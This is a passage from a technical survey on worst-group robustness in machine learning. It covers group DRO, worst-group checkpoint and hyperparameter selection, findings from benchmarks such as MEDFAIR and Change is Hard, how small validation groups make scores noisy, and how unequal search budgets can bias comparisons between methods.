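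Other work applies worst-group objectives when training language models on human preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the answer someone marked as better relative to the other. People disagree about which answers are better, and DPO can serve some groups better than others. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trained four models to match the most common survey answers of different groups. The match improved for every group, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups grew.

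Group Robust Preference Optimization (Ramesh et al., 2024) applies group DRO to this problem. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as computing a separate DPO loss for each group and optimising for the worst-case weighting of those losses. A group's weight grows with its past loss, and according to *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) the method also scales the weights by group size so that small groups are not at a disadvantage. *TPO* (2026) adds protection against changes in the prompts and in the preferences within each group. As a result, training aims for a finite lead of the preferred answer over the other, whereas ordinary DPO increases that lead without limit. By the reasoning of Zhai and colleagues, this would not be enough to keep the weights relevant, because a large enough model could reach the ideal lead on every pair at once.

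Optimising directly for the worst-served group is not always the best way to help it. *APPA* (2026) compared ways of combining several groups' rewards when training a language model on survey questions. Rewarding the model by its lowest group score made the groups fairly equal, but the worst-served group did better under a rule that adjusted each group's influence during training.

In reasoning tasks, the groups may have nothing to do with people. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group mathematics problems by how often the model has recently solved them, so a problem changes group as the model improves. They give more weight to the groups with higher average loss. On models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by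 a relative 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0% over Group Relative Policy Optimization. That baseline has the same initials as the method of Ramesh and colleagues but is unrelated to it. Its "groups" are sets of answers to the same question.

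## What is worst-group early stopping, and what does it change?

Worst-group early stopping keeps the checkpoint that does best for its worst-served group on validation data. Worst-group selection uses the same rule to choose among models trained with different hyperparameters. Both work with standard training as well as with group DRO. They can only choose among models that training has already produced, but the choice can matter. On medical images, changing the selection rule significantly improved standard training for the worst-served group. None of ten alternative training methods did so, but they had to pass a much stricter statistical test.

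### Choosing a checkpoint and choosing a configuration

A developer who tunes a model makes two choices, which papers often merge under the name "model selection":

1. Train with one configuration, and after every epoch score the current checkpoint on each group's validation examples.
2. Keep the checkpoint that scores best under some rule. This is the choice of checkpoint.
3. Repeat for every configuration, which leaves one checkpoint per configuration.
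4. Compare those checkpoints under a rule, possibly a different one, and keep the best. This is the choice of configuration.
5. Score that one model on the test set.

The choice of checkpoint matters most when the group scores move a lot during training, as they did for standard training on Waterbirds.

A developer can let every run finish and then use the validation score to pick a checkpoint, or can also use the score to end the run early. The usual method is to set a patience, which is a fixed number of epochs to wait for an improvement. Suppose the patience is three epochs and the worst-group validation accuracy in successive epochs is 0.60, 0.68, 0.72, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.72. Training stops after epoch 6 because the last three epochs have equalled but not beaten the 0.72 from epoch 3. The developer keeps the epoch 3 checkpoint, even if epoch 7 would have reached 0.79.

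The best validation measure can therefore depend on whether it is also used to stop the run. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared stopping with patience and choosing a checkpoint after the full run, using 26 tabular data sets and two image collections. They measured how far the test score of the chosen checkpoint fell short of the best test score anywhere in the full run. When every run finished, choosing by the metric of interest, such as accuracy, often did at least as well as choosing by validation loss. With patience, metrics such as accuracy could leave a larger shortfall, and no measure was best in every case. The study did not cover groups, but the problem is probably worse for worst-group scores. They are computed from fewer examples, so they fluctuate more and can exhaust the patience by chance.

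### Four selection rules

Let a candidate $c$ be a checkpoint or a configuration, $s_g(c)$ its validation score on group $g$, and $w_g$ the group's share of the data. One candidate dominates another if it scores at least as well on every group and better on at least one.

| Rule | Which candidate the developer keeps |
|---|---|
| Average | the one with the highest $\sum_g w_g\, s_g(c)$ |
| Worst-group | the one with the highest $\min_g s_g(c)$ |
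| Minimax Pareto | the one with the highest $\min_g s_g(c)$ among those that no other candidate dominates |
| Distance to the optimum (DTO) | the one with the smallest $\sqrt{\sum_g (u_g - s_g(c))^2}$, where $u_g$ is the best score of any candidate on group $g$ |

The utopia point is the point with coordinates $u_g$, where every group has its best observed score. Usually no single candidate reaches it.

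Suppose that 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, and that a run has produced three checkpoints with these validation accuracies:

| | Group A | Group B | Average | Worst group | Distance to (0.92, 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.854 | **0.80** | 0.060 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 0.92 | 0.74 | **0.902** | 0.74 | 0.060 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.888 | 0.78 | **0.028** |

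The average rule selects checkpoint 2, the worst-group rule checkpoint 1 and DTO checkpoint 3. None of the three checkpoints dominates another, so all are defensible, and the choice depends on how to weigh the groups. Among 1,000 people, moving from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 1 prevents 6 errors in group B and causes 54 in group A. Moving to checkpoint 3 instead prevents 4 errors in group B and causes 18 in group A.

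Minimax Pareto selection also picks checkpoint 1. It can differ from plain worst-group selection only when candidates tie on worst-group score, because a candidate that dominates the one with the best worst-group score must at least match that score and can't exceed it. For example, a further checkpoint with 0.84 on group A and 0.80 on group B would tie with checkpoint 1 on worst-group accuracy. The Pareto condition rules it out because it is less accurate on group A and no more accurate on group B, whereas the plain minimax rule would allow this levelling down.

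DTO weights every group equally regardless of size, and its choice of checkpoint depends on the other candidates. Adding a checkpoint that scores 0.60 on group A and 0.88 on group B moves the utopia point to (0.92, 0.88), even though none of the four rules selects the new checkpoint. Checkpoint 1 is then 0.100 from the utopia point and checkpoint 3 is 0.102, so the DTO choice switches from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 1.

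DTO also refers to more than one measure. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) uses it for early stopping and for comparing methods, but its two axes are overall accuracy and a parity score based on gaps in true positive rates. A model can therefore move closer to the optimum by levelling down. The paper describes the optimum as the best observed performance and fairness, but the distances in its results are measured from a perfect score of 100 on both axes. One advantage of a fixed target is that adding a poor candidate can't change the ranking of the others.

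With many groups, the single worst group's score is an unstable guide for choosing hyperparameters. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) proposes averaging the scores of the few worst groups instead. Once there were enough groups, choosing by the average of the three worst gave higher worst-group test accuracy than choosing by the single worst. In one of the paper's more diverse settings, even overall validation accuracy was a slightly better guide to worst-group test accuracy than worst-group validation accuracy was.

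Worst-group selection works as intended when data are plentiful. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) tuned several algorithms on simulated data with 26,000 training points per run. Tuning generally lowered whichever loss it targeted, worst-group or total. The exception was the Sleeping Expert algorithm, for which worst-group tuning substantially raised the total loss and barely helped the worst group.

### When the two choices follow different rules

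A paper that reports "worst-group selection" may have used it only to choose hyperparameters or only to choose the stopping epoch. In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) extend group DRO to guard against arbitrary contamination in a small share of the data. In their test on CivilComments, they set the size of that share by worst-group validation accuracy, but within each run they kept the epoch with the lowest mean loss.

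Choosing epochs by average score and then runs by worst-group score can discard good checkpoints. Suppose run X produced the three checkpoints in the table above, and the checkpoint with the best average in run Y scores 0.90 on group A and 0.76 on group B. If the developer picks each run's epoch by average score, they keep run X's checkpoint 2, which has a worst-group accuracy of 0.74. Worst-group selection between the runs then favours run Y, at 0.76, because the developer has already discarded run X's checkpoint 1, at 0.80.

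In Chen and colleagues' results, standard training had only 2.2% accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, compared with 45.6% for group DRO and 51.6% for their own method. They used linear models on simple word features because they wanted to compare training objectives, not reach high accuracy. Choosing epochs by low mean loss favours those that suit the largest groups, so other epochs from the same standard training runs may have done better on the worst group.

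### What MEDFAIR found

Zong and colleagues tested average, minimax Pareto and DTO selection in the MEDFAIR benchmark (2022, published in 2023). They first reviewed how 17 earlier fairness papers had chosen their models. Five gave no rule. Three used the worst group's validation score, and three avoided the choice by reporting the whole trade-off between fairness and accuracy. One reported the best test result for each metric separately, which uses the test data for selection and so inflates every method's results. The other five used overall validation measures, DTO or an unspecified validation criterion. Because the rules differed so much, results from different papers are not comparable even on the same data.

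The benchmark covers ten data sets, including chest X-rays, skin photographs, eye scans, CT scans and brain MRI. The smallest hold a few hundred scans or fewer and the largest holds 370,955 X-rays. The groups are defined by age, sex, race or skin type, one attribute at a time, which gives 18 combinations of data set and attribute for testing on data from the same source as the training data. The eleven algorithms are:

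- standard training
- balanced training
- a shared network with a separate classifier for each group
- three adversarial methods, which try to remove information about the group from the network's internal representation
- two disentanglement methods, which try to separate that information from what the diagnosis needs
- group DRO
- two methods that seek solutions whose loss barely changes when the parameters do, called SWAD and SAM

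For every method and combination, the authors tried 20 configurations of a small image network (ResNet-18). They repeated each experiment with three random seeds and trained over 7,000 models in all.

Every run stopped once the worst group's validation AUC had gone five epochs without improving, so even the models picked by average AUC came from runs that used worst-group early stopping. The benchmark isolates the choice of configuration and does not measure how much worst-group early stopping helped. For standard training, the 20 configurations differed only in their learning rate.

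To compare the rules, the authors ranked them from 1 (best) to 3 within each of the 18 combinations. The Friedman test asks whether the mean ranks differ by more than chance would produce. If they do, the Nemenyi test compares the options in pairs, and two of them differ significantly if their mean ranks are further apart than

$$\mathrm{CD} = q \sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $k$ is the number of options and $N$ the number of combinations. The constant $q$ grows with $k$, because a larger field gives more chances for a fluke. At the 5% level it is 2.34 for three options, which makes the critical difference 0.78.

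| Selection rule, standard training | Mean rank, worst-group AUC | Mean rank, gap between groups | Mean rank, overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.53 | 2.29 | 1.56 |
| DTO | 1.93 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| Minimax Pareto | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.29 |

Minimax Pareto selection ranked 1.04 places above average selection on worst-group AUC, a significant difference, and 0.73 places below it on overall AUC, which just missed significance. Zong and colleagues conclude that the worst-group gain need not bring a significant loss in overall AUC. This describes the test result correctly, but the result is too close to the threshold to show that there is no loss.

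Ranks also don't show the size of the effect. Minimax Pareto selection gave the higher worst-group AUC in 14 of the 18 combinations. (Another table in the paper has slightly different figures for two of them, which would make it 13.) On a scale where a perfect AUC is 100, the average gain was about one point and the median gain about half a point. Overall AUC fell by half a point or slightly more on average. On the two large X-ray collections, worst-group AUC changed by less than 0.6 points in every case. The big changes came from small data sets, with a gain of 8.0 points on lung scans grouped by age and a loss of 6.8 on eye scans. The lung collection has about 300 scans, with a fifth of them in the test set, so chance could account for much of that gain.

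Zong and colleagues then used minimax Pareto selection for all eleven algorithms. Standard training had a mean rank of 5.12 on worst-group AUC, and group DRO had 5.69. SWAD, which averages the model's parameters over many training steps and needs no group labels, had the best mean rank, 2.79. None of the ten alternatives was significantly better than standard training on worst-group AUC, overall AUC or the gap between groups.

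This is a weaker result than it sounds. With eleven algorithms and 18 combinations, the critical difference is about 3.6 ranks. To beat standard training, an algorithm would have needed a mean rank on worst-group AUC of about 1.6 in a field of eleven. SWAD gave a higher worst-group AUC than standard training in 14 of 18 combinations, by an average of 1.9 points. That is as consistent as the benefit of minimax Pareto selection, and larger, but it fell short of significance because the test allowed for ten rivals and not two. The stricter threshold is legitimate, since the best of ten rivals will often look good by luck. It does mean that the benchmark can't show that selection matters more than the algorithm. (The 18 combinations are not independent either, because the same images appear under age, sex and race.)

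The evidence on group DRO is less ambiguous. Group DRO had a higher worst-group AUC than standard training in 8 of the 18 combinations and was 0.6 points lower on average. In eight further comparisons, models were trained on one X-ray or MRI collection and tested on another. Group DRO ranked last of the eleven methods for worst-group AUC in these comparisons, with a mean rank of 8.25, compared with 3.88 for standard training.

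If a new method uses worst-group selection and its baseline uses average selection, part of the difference in their results comes from the selection rule. The baseline could have gained that part too by using worst-group selection, with no addition except group labels in the validation set.

### Making the worst group the objective of tuning

Trying configurations one at a time is expensive when there are several hyperparameters. Bilevel optimisation adjusts them during training instead. An inner problem fits the model to the training data for given hyperparameters, while an outer problem changes the hyperparameters to improve the result on validation data. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, make the outer objective the worst group's validation loss:

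$$\hat{\psi} = \arg\min_{\psi} \; \max_{g} \; L_g^{\mathrm{val}}\big(\hat{W}_{\psi}\big)$$

Here $\psi$ denotes the hyperparameters, such as the weight decay and the strength of the penalty that keeps the group weights near uniform. $\hat{W}_\psi$ is the model that group DRO produces with those hyperparameters. This is worst-group selection over a continuous range of configurations.

They prove a guarantee, and its central step applies to any kind of worst-group selection. Write $L(\psi)$ for the true worst-group loss of the model trained with $\psi$ and $L^{\mathrm{val}}(\psi)$ for its worst-group loss on the validation set. Suppose the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every candidate, and let $\psi^*$ be the candidate with the lowest true loss. Then

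$$L(\hat{\psi}) \;\le\; L^{\mathrm{val}}(\hat{\psi}) + \varepsilon \;\le\; L^{\mathrm{val}}(\psi^*) + \varepsilon \;\le\; L(\psi^*) + 2\varepsilon$$

The middle inequality holds because $\hat{\psi}$ has the lowest validation loss among the candidates. The chosen model's true worst-group loss is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ above that of the best candidate. For instance, if validation losses are accurate to within 0.05, this gap is at most 0.10.

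The guarantee is only useful if $\varepsilon$ is small, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks with the square root of the number of validation examples in the smallest group, $n$. If losses can't exceed $M$ in size, the formula in the proof makes $\varepsilon$ at least $20M/\sqrt{n}$. The CelebA validation set has 182 blond men, so $2\varepsilon$ is about $3M$ or more. Two losses can't differ by more than $2M$ anyway, so the bound is uninformative here. The smallest group would need about 160,000 validation examples to bring the bound down to $0.1M$. The proof shows what the error depends on, but its numerical bound is too loose to rely on.

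The proof also assumes a convex loss and an exact solution to the outer problem. In the experiments, the outer problem also fits most of the network to the validation data, as in the earlier method of Shen, He and colleagues. The theory covers this only if every network parameter counts as a hyperparameter, and $\varepsilon$ grows with the square root of the number of hyperparameters.

Shen, Lin and Wang tested the approach on data in which the smallest group itself changes between training and testing. In their version of CelebA, for example, the blond men wear glasses only in the test images. Ordinary group DRO reached 59.2% worst-group accuracy on this dataset, and the bilevel version reached 77.0%. A variant that also guards against changes within each group reached 82.8% when it learned its hyperparameters and 82.1% when the researchers chose them from a grid. The last two figures are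 indistinguishable, since the standard deviations were about three points over three runs. Most of the improvement over ordinary group DRO therefore probably comes from fitting the network to validation data rather than from better hyperparameters.

Learning the hyperparameters sometimes still saves computing time. On CelebA, one bilevel run took 129 seconds, while one run of the single-level method it extends took 3,145 seconds, and the single-level method also needs a search over 16 configurations. On a data set of coloured digits, a bilevel run took 6,674 seconds and a single-level run took 405, so searching all 16 configurations would have taken about as long as the bilevel run.

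## What must the validation set contain?

To choose a model by its worst-group accuracy, a developer needs enough validation examples from that group to measure it, and usually group labels to identify them. The best-tested substitute for group labels is worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the predicted classes. In a large 2023 benchmark, selecting models this way came close to the best possible choice on average, but it did much worse on CelebA, where the worst group is a small part of its class. Group proportions matter too, because a balanced validation set can expose a misleading cue even without group labels.

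### What group labels are worth

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 data sets. Besides Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, the data sets cover other photographs, clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each algorithm on each data set, they drew 16 configurations at random, picked the best and retrained it with three random seeds. They ran the comparison with group labels in both the training and validation sets, in the validation set only, and in neither.

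Without group labels in the validation set, worst-group selection becomes worst-class selection. This needs no extra annotation, because the model is already trained to predict the class labels. Group DRO also has to treat classes as groups when the training set has no group labels. On CelebA, for example, it then balances blond against dark-haired people and ignores gender.

Yang and colleagues compared stopping rules by recording validation scores throughout training and noting which checkpoint each rule would keep. They compared each checkpoint's worst-group test accuracy with that of an oracle, which keeps the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table shows the average shortfall in percentage points.

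| Stopping rule | Six representative data sets | All 12 data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Highest balanced accuracy (mean over classes) | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Smallest accuracy gap between classes | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Highest overall AUC | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 10.2 |

Overall accuracy did worst on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, with a shortfall of 30.9 points. One class there is about nine times as large as the other, so a model can be right about 90% of the time by always predicting the larger class. On MetaShift, which has nearly equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, the shortfall was only 1.9 points. AUC also did poorly, although it does not depend on class sizes. A model can rank patients well and still use a cut-off that puts nearly everyone in the larger class, which leaves its accuracy on the smaller class low.

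Worst-class accuracy has a blind spot. The accuracy $a_y$ on class $y$ is a weighted average of the accuracies $a_g$ of the groups in it,

$$a_y = \sum_{g \in y} w_{g|y} \, a_g$$

where $w_{g|y}$ is the group's share of the class. A small group therefore barely affects it. Men make up about 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training set. If a model is right for 95% of blond women and 50% of blond men, its accuracy on blond people is still 92%. Worst-class selection can reject a model that neglects blond people in general, but it hardly registers one that neglects only the men.

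The results for group DRO suggest that this matters in practice. The table shows its worst-group test accuracy in the three settings.

| | Group labels in training and validation | Group labels in validation only | No group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78.6% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| CelebA | 89.0% | 78.5% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 70.6% | 69.5% | 61.5% |
| MultiNLI | 76.0% | 69.3% | 64.1% |

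The first column overstates performance, because the researchers selected those models by their test accuracy. For the other two columns, they trained group DRO on classes and changed only the selection rule. Without the validation labels, accuracy fell by 10.2 points on CelebA, 8.0 on CivilComments and 5.2 on MultiNLI, but not on Waterbirds.

Yang and colleagues conclude that group labels may not be necessary for validation, since the average drop without them was under 2 points across all methods. That average includes many cases where the labels made no difference. Standard training on CelebA, for instance, had a worst-group accuracy of 57.6% with or without them. The labels helped more with methods that rebalance the data. Resampling CelebA's classes equally gave a worst-group accuracy of 82.2% with group labels for validation and 74.1% without.

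### The ranking without any group labels

Three of the 20 algorithms cannot train without group labels. Of the other 17, the two with the highest average scores train a network as usual and then refit only its last layer on class-balanced data. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which refits on validation data, scored 66.2%, and classifier re-training, which reuses the training data, scored 66.1%. A variant of classifier re-training came third with 65.4%, group DRO fourth with 64.5%, and standard training 13th with 59.9%. Plain resampling of the classes scored 64.3%, so group DRO's changing weights improved on it by only 0.2 points.

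Most of group DRO's lead over standard training comes from a single data set, CheXpert, where its worst-group accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 41.7% for standard training. On MIMIC-CXR, another X-ray collection, it was slightly behind, at 67.4% compared with 68.6%. This is probably because balancing the classes helps only when they are unequal, and MIMIC-CXR's are already fairly close, at roughly 60:40. Group labels did help on MIMIC-CXR, where group DRO reached 74.4% with them and standard training 68.9%, though the researchers again selected both by test accuracy.

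The overall averages are also inconsistent, because they do not use worst-group accuracy for three of the data sets. For CXRMultisite, which combines the two X-ray collections, the summary lists 59.2% for group DRO and 50.1% for standard training, but in the detailed results both methods have a worst-group accuracy of zero. On the nine data sets with consistent figures, group DRO leads standard training by 4.4 points, or by 0.8 excluding CheXpert.

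### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Group DRO's gain on CheXpert came with lower average accuracy (79.2%, compared with 88.6% for standard training) and lower worst-case precision (28.6%, compared with 42.3%). Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest precision for any class. A model finds more members of the smaller class when it predicts that class more readily. But when the other class is nine times as large, even a modest error rate there produces more false positives than true positives.

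On several data sets, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Worst-group accuracy cannot reveal this problem when each group contains only one label, because false positives for a class then count as errors in other groups. Developers who select models by worst-group accuracy should therefore also check precision, particularly in medicine, where false positives can lead to the wrong treatment.

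### Recent attempts to select without group labels

Many methods that train without group labels still rely on them to choose the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used group labels to make this choice for every method it compared, including those designed to avoid them in training. This treats the methods equally, but a developer without group labels could not expect the same results.

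*Rank2Replace* (2026) uses class labels instead. It selects by the sum of balanced accuracy and macro F1, which is the average across classes of a score combining precision and recall. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, macro F1 alone had a shortfall of 5.6 points over the 12 data sets, more than twice that of worst-class accuracy. Unlike worst-class accuracy, however, F1 penalises low precision.

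A more ambitious approach is to let the model infer the groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* selects checkpoints by their worst accuracy on any inferred group, so the choice depends on how accurate the inference is. The method works in rounds and stops when this score falls more than 1.96 standard errors below its best value so far, so small random drops don't stop it. On one data set, UMNIST, the score became less reliable for ranking checkpoints, but the selected model still had a worst-group test accuracy of 93.7%.

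*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports that its rule for setting one of the method's coefficients without group labels selected the same value as plain validation loss in every run. The chosen models gained 2.1 points of average accuracy over a matched run of continued training but dropped 12.6 points in worst-group accuracy (uncertainty interval 3.7 to 21.6). The paper concludes that anyone aiming for worst-group accuracy needs group labels or a proxy they can justify.

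### How many examples does the smallest group need?

Labels are of little use if the worst group has too few examples. If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the validation set has $n$ independent examples of it, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a group's measured accuracy depends on the number of validation examples from that group, not on the size of the whole validation set. If the true accuracy is 0.8, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points with 50 examples from the group and 1.3 points with 1,000. A standard error of 2 points requires 400 examples from the group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, a random sample would need about 40,000 examples to include that many.

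Choosing the best of many configurations makes the error worse, because the winner is likely to be one that had good luck. Suppose 50 configurations all have a true accuracy of 80% on the worst group, and each one's measured accuracy has an independent error. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. With 50 examples, the winner therefore looks about $2.25 \times 5.7 \approx 13$ points better than it is, with a measured accuracy near 93%. (The normal curve slightly overstates this, and an exact calculation gives about 12 points.)

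In practice the errors are not independent, because every configuration faces the same validation examples. If the 50 people happen to be easy cases, all the scores rise together, and this doesn't help one configuration beat another. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two configurations. Each measured accuracy is then

$$\hat{a}_c = p + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\, Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\, Z_c\right)$$

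where $Z_0$ is the luck that all configurations share, $Z_c$ is the luck of configuration $c$ alone, and both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Only $Z_c$ differs between configurations, so the winner's average excess shrinks to $2.25\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves it. The table gives the figures for a true accuracy of 80%, including a group the size of the 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set.

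| Examples in the worst group | Standard error | Excess of the best of 50, independent errors | Excess of the best of 50, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 12.7 points | 6.4 points |
| 182 | 3.0 points | 6.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |

When all the configurations are equally good, this excess does no harm as long as the developer reports the test score and not the winning validation score. When some configurations really are better, the developer may pick a worse one. Suppose one has a true worst-group accuracy of 84% and another 80%. If their errors are independent, the worse one gets the higher score about 30% of the time with 50 examples and about 1% of the time with 1,000.

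Taking the minimum over groups adds a bias in the other direction, because the lowest-scoring group is likely to be one whose score fell below its true accuracy by chance. If a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of four groups and the validation set has 50 examples of each, the lowest of the four scores averages about 74%. With 16 such groups, it averages about 70%. Worst-group scores are therefore hard to compare between studies that divide the same data differently. NICO++, a collection of photographs with 60 classes and 6 settings, such as grass or water, is an extreme case. Yang and colleagues set aside 25 validation images for each combination of class and setting, so each group's score has a standard error of 8 points at an accuracy of 80%.

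Groups can be smaller still. Delzer and Bender, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately tested methods with little data. In one design, the 200 validation images were split into two groups of 98 and two groups of 2. Accuracy on a group of 2 can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model whose true accuracy on such a group is 60% has a 36% chance of scoring 100% and a 16% chance of scoring 0%.

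To limit this problem, Delzer and Bender used the average of the four group accuracies to decide when to stop training. But one image from a small group still changes that average by 12.5 points, while one from a large group changes it by about 0.25 points. They concluded that the shortage of minority examples made model selection and hyperparameter tuning unreliable.

### Should a developer with little data still use the worst group's score?

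*Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) compared tuning by worst-group loss with tuning by total loss in simulations, which favoured worst-group tuning when there were 26,000 training points. The algorithms had to predict a curve from noisy points, and the groups were overlapping intervals along the curve. Improving the fit on one interval reduced the total loss but could raise the smallest group's loss, so minimising worst-group loss and minimising total loss required different hyperparameters.

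When the researchers repeated the simulations with 260 training points, worst-group tuning became unreliable. For Sleeping Expert, a randomised algorithm, it even led to a higher worst-group loss than tuning by total loss. The researchers recommend tuning for the measure that matters in the application when validation data are plentiful, but say total loss is often more reliable when validation data are scarce.

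This advice seems to conflict with the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, where selecting models by overall accuracy led to a 15-point drop, but the main source of error differed. In the simulations, noise in the worst-group loss did more harm than selecting models by the total. On CheXpert, the larger problem was that selecting by overall accuracy, despite its small sampling error, consistently led to models that did poorly on the smaller class.

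Class-based measures are a reasonable compromise, since a class usually has many more examples than its smallest group. Another compromise is to average each configuration's validation score over several training runs, as *Rank2Replace* does. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in individual runs, but every run is scored on the same validation examples, so it cannot make up for a group that has only a few of them.

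### What if the validation mix differs from the training mix?

A developer can oversample a rare group to get more validation examples of it. This makes the group's score more precise and does not bias the accuracy measured within any group, but it changes every measure that averages over groups.

In the Waterbirds validation set, half of the waterbirds are on land, compared with 5% in the training set. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of waterbirds on water and 60% of those on land. With the training mix, its accuracy on waterbirds would be $0.95 \times 95 + 0.05 \times 60 = 93\%$. With the validation mix, it would be 77.5%, so even a developer without background labels can see that something is wrong.

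This probably explains why group DRO lost nothing on Waterbirds when Yang and colleagues removed the validation group labels. On CelebA, where blond men make up about 0.9% of both the training and validation sets, it lost 10.2 points. The losses from the stopping rules follow the same pattern. Choosing by overall accuracy lost 7.2 points on Waterbirds and 18.6 on CelebA, while choosing by worst-class accuracy lost 0.8 and 5.0. The two data sets differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the validation set's group mix. Still, success on Waterbirds without group labels is weak evidence about data whose validation set has the same imbalance as the training set.

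Delzer and Bender broaden this criticism, arguing that earlier evaluations made tuning artificially easy by using validation sets with plenty of minority examples. In medicine, they argue, the training and validation sets usually come from the same scarce and biased source, so they make their own validation sets as unbalanced as their training sets. Their objection has less force where a developer has the resources to deliberately collect more minority examples.

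An oversampled validation set also gives misleading estimates of the model's average accuracy and precision in deployment. If the set has group labels, the developer can easily correct average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its expected share of the population. Precision needs the same correction because it depends on how common each class is.

### Fitting a model to the validation data

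The mix matters even more when a method also learns from the validation set. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, DFR trained a network on the training set and then refitted its last layer on balanced validation data. With group labels, its worst-group accuracy was 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA. Without them it could balance only the classes, and its accuracy was 89.0% on Waterbirds but 73.7% on CelebA. Balancing the classes was enough on Waterbirds because the validation set had already broken the link between bird and background. (The researchers selected the models with group labels by test accuracy, which probably accounts for a little of the difference.)

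The Waterbirds validation set also has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set, so a method that fits to it gets both a better mix of groups and more examples of the hardest group.

A developer who uses such a method still needs fresh examples for selection, so has to split the validation set. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) used half of the validation set for fitting in its main experiments. In further tests on Waterbirds, using a larger share for fitting improved group robustness, but this leaves fewer examples for selection. If a group's accuracy is 80%, reducing its selection examples from 100 to 50 raises the standard error of the accuracy estimate from 4.0 to 5.7 points. A very small group may therefore have too few examples to do both fitting and selection well.

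## How should hyperparameter search be shared out in a fair comparison?

A fair comparison tries the same number of configurations for each method, draws them from ranges that suit that method, and uses the same selection rule for all. If one method gets more attempts, its best model will usually look better even when the methods are equally good. Searching separately for each group also helps, because it shows the best score each group can reach and how far any single model falls short of it. However, a separate search needs plenty of validation data, and a developer can deploy the resulting models only if the system has access to each person's group.

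### How unequal search creates a winner

Suppose two methods are identical, and the true worst-group accuracies of their configurations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points. A researcher tries $k$ configurations of a method and keeps the one with the highest true accuracy. On average, its accuracy is $4\,m_k$ points above the mean, where $m_k$ is the expected value of the largest of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

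| Configurations tried, $k$ | $m_k$ | Expected lead over the mean configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.5 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 9.0 points |

If one of two identical methods gets 5 configurations and the other gets 50, the second should come out about 4.3 points ahead. It will win about 91% of the time, because each of the 55 configurations is equally likely to be the best and 50 of them belong to it. A fresh test set can reveal that a model's validation score was lucky, but it won't reveal this problem, because the winning model really is better. Its advantage comes from the larger search rather than the method.

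The size of the lead depends on assuming that accuracies are normally distributed. Real accuracies cannot exceed 100% and often cluster below some ceiling, which makes extra attempts less valuable. If the accuracies were spread evenly over a range with the same standard deviation, the expected leads would be 4.6 points for 5 configurations and 6.7 for 50, a difference of only 2 points.

Noisy validation scores also reduce the benefit of a longer search. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the validation errors are independent with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected true lead of the chosen configuration is

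$$m_k \, \frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

With 50 validation examples in the worst group and an accuracy near 80%, $\sigma$ is 5.7 points, so the expected leads are 2.7 points for 5 configurations and 5.2 for 50.

Methods also differ in how much they depend on tuning. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), the five best configurations of a method were closer together in worst-group test accuracy if the method used group labels. Such methods would therefore have lost less from a search of fewer than 50 configurations. A study that allows five attempts per method probably favours group DRO, which uses group labels, over standard training, even though both get the same number of attempts.

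### Three levels of search

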